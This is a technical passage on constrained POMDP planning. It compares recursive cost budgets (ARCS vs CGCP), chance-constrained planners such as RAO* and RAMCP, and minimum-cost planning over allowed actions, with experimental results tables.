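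Under a cost limit, the actions an agent can take also depend on the cost it has already incurred. The belief is a sufficient statistic for the hidden state, but it does not record that cost. A rover with a budget of 5 can reach the same belief after incurring a cost of 0 or 4, leaving 5 or 1 of the budget. An action with an expected cost of 2 fits only if 5 remains.

Ho and colleagues therefore apply the limit to every history that can occur. The expected cost spent so far plus the expected cost still to come must never exceed it. The agent tracks its remaining budget d, which starts at the limit and changes after action a from belief b to

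d′ = (d − C(b, a))/γ

where C(b, a) is the expected cost of the action. Dynamic programming works on pairs of a belief and a budget, and some deterministic policy is always optimal if any policy meets the constraint. The rover may no longer cross A after "rocky", so its best plan is to take B.

The budget counts expected costs, so surviving a risk doesn't restore any of it. Suppose the corridor robot has an undiscounted failure limit of 5%. After three readings of "interior", R uses 3.2%, leaving 1.8% even if the robot doesn't fall. With discounting, an unspent budget grows. At γ = 0.95, a limit of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 90 steps without risk, and the agent is then allowed to take an action that is certain to cause an accident.

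Whether the original limit is a mistake depends on its purpose. A company with a hundred rovers and a fixed repair budget would prefer the plan that earns 12, because both plans have the same expected repair cost. An operator who wants every decision to be defensible when it is made would prefer the recursive version.

Ho and colleagues tested ARCS, their search algorithm for the recursive version, against CGCP, an existing algorithm for ordinary constrained POMDPs. They also ran a version of CGCP that replans at every step. A violation means the agent's remaining budget fell below zero.

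| Problem | CGCP violations | CGCP reward | Replanning violations | Replanning reward | ARCS violations | ARCS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-branch example | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Constrained Tiger | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | 0% | −5.75 |
| RockSample 4, 4 | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 0% | 6.52 |
| RockSample 5, 7 | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 0% | 11.77 |
| RockSample 7, 8 | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 0% | 6.61 |
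| Tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 0% | 1.03 |

CGCP's policies generally met the limit on average, so its violations show how often a policy meets one definition but not the other. The recursive constraint reduced reward only slightly on RockSample(5,7), but by more than a third on RockSample(7,8) and Tunnels.

If ARCS terminates, its policy meets the constraint and is within a chosen tolerance of the best reward. But it may never terminate, because some problems require an infinitely deep search. At beliefs it has not explored, ARCS assumes that the agent follows a policy chosen for low cost, so its cost estimate is an upper bound.

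RAO\*, an earlier algorithm for chance-constrained POMDPs, uses optimistic estimates at unexplored beliefs, so it can understate the risk if it stops early. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, the risk limit is 2/3 and RAO\* estimates a risk of 1/4 for a policy whose real risk is 3/4. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) notes that RAO\* discards actions only if they fail a necessary condition for meeting the limit, and may therefore keep an action that exceeds the limit.

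Chatterjee and colleagues instead propose RAMCP, a planner that starts with a risk estimate of 1 and lowers it only as its simulations produce runs with a high enough payoff.

### Minimising cost among the allowed actions

If the agent's starting support is winning, it needs neither a penalty nor a risk budget. It can use its support to decide which actions are allowed and its belief to choose the cheapest of them. Chatterjee and colleagues do this for an agent that has to reach a target with probability 1 at the lowest expected cost. With n steps left, the lowest cost is

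Vₙ(b) = min over a in Allow(supp b) of [c(b, a) + Σ_o T(o | b, a) · Vₙ₋₁(b′)]

where V₀ = 0, c(b, a) is the expected cost of the action and b′ is the updated belief. The only change from ordinary dynamic programming is that the minimum ranges over the allowed actions. No saving in cost can make a forbidden action available.

Wrong probabilities then affect only the cost. In the corridor with a sensor, a robot that starts in cell 1 and must visit cell 3 needs 2/s² moves on average under the best policy, where s is the probability that a move succeeds. This is about 2.5 moves for s = 0.9 and 3.1 for s = 0.8, but the allowed actions are the same for both values.

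A safety shield restricts an agent without a target to safe policies. Discounting may then affect which safe policy the agent chooses, but it cannot make the agent accept a late accident.

If every step before the target has a cost of at least 1, any policy with a positive probability of never reaching the target has infinite expected cost. Requiring a policy to reach the target with probability 1 therefore excludes no policy with finite expected cost.

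Positive costs also make the optimal cost approximable. The algorithm minimises the cost of the first k steps and then switches to choosing allowed actions at random, which reaches the target almost surely. Let Tₖ be the expected cost of the first k steps and αₖ the probability that the agent has not arrived by then. Let U be the highest expected cost of the random policy from any winning support and any true state in it. Then

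Tₖ ≤ optimal cost ≤ Tₖ + αₖ · U

The algorithm increases k until αₖ · U is at most the tolerance ε. Every step costs at least 1, so αₖ is at most U/k, and the algorithm stops by k = U²/ε.

In the corridor, U is about 5.8 moves. For a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm stops after about ten steps, well within the general bound of about 3,400. In the worst case, as with the loops of prime length, the number of steps is doubly exponential in the number of states.

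If some costs can be negative, no algorithm can approximate the optimal cost in every POMDP. The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can always decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. In the POMDP, the agent can play a word as often as it likes before it goes to the target. Each attempt costs −1 if the automaton accepts and 1 if it doesn't. With an acceptance probability of 0.51, each attempt lowers the expected cost by 0.02, so 5,000 attempts lower it by 100. The optimal cost is therefore −∞ if some word has an acceptance probability above 1/2. If no word does, the agent does best to go straight to the target at a cost of 1. Even a very rough estimate of the optimal cost would be enough to decide whether such a word exists.

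The combined method is limited when an agent can incur both positive and negative costs on its way to a target. The supports still determine which actions are allowed, but the minimum-cost policy may be impossible to approximate.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested an approximate version of the algorithm and an exact version with a tolerance of 10% and a time limit of 20 minutes. They compared both with RTDP-Bel, an existing planner that works only if the agent can reach the target from every state. The table shows the expected cost and the computing time for the problems in which every step costs 1.

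| Problem | States | Exact version | Approximate version | RTDP-Bel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze, small | 12 | 4.6 (0.5 s) | 4.6 (0.06 s) | not applicable |
| Cheese maze, large | 16 | 6.4 (12 s) | 6.4 (0.3 s) | not applicable |
| Grid | 11 | 3.18 (0.3 s) | 3.68 (0.2 s) | not applicable |
| Robot with unreliable moves | 15 | 7.25 (7 s) | 7.25 (0.08 s) | not applicable |
| Hallway | 61 | time-out | 6.09 (284 s) | 6.26 (282 s) |
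| Hallway 2 | 94 | time-out | 4.69 (414 s) | 4.46 (413 s) |

Finding the allowed actions took less than a tenth of a second on all six problems. On the largest version of RockSample, with 12,545 states, it took 79 seconds. The exact version ran out of time on every problem with more than 16 states. The approximate version was as good as the exact one on three of the four small problems, but its cost on Grid was 16% higher.

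The comparison with RTDP-Bel does not test the restriction to allowed actions. If the agent can reach the target from every state, every support is winning and every action is allowed, so both planners choose from the same actions. This applies to both Hallway problems and RockSample. Only the problems with traps the agent can't escape test the restriction, and the largest of these has 16 states.
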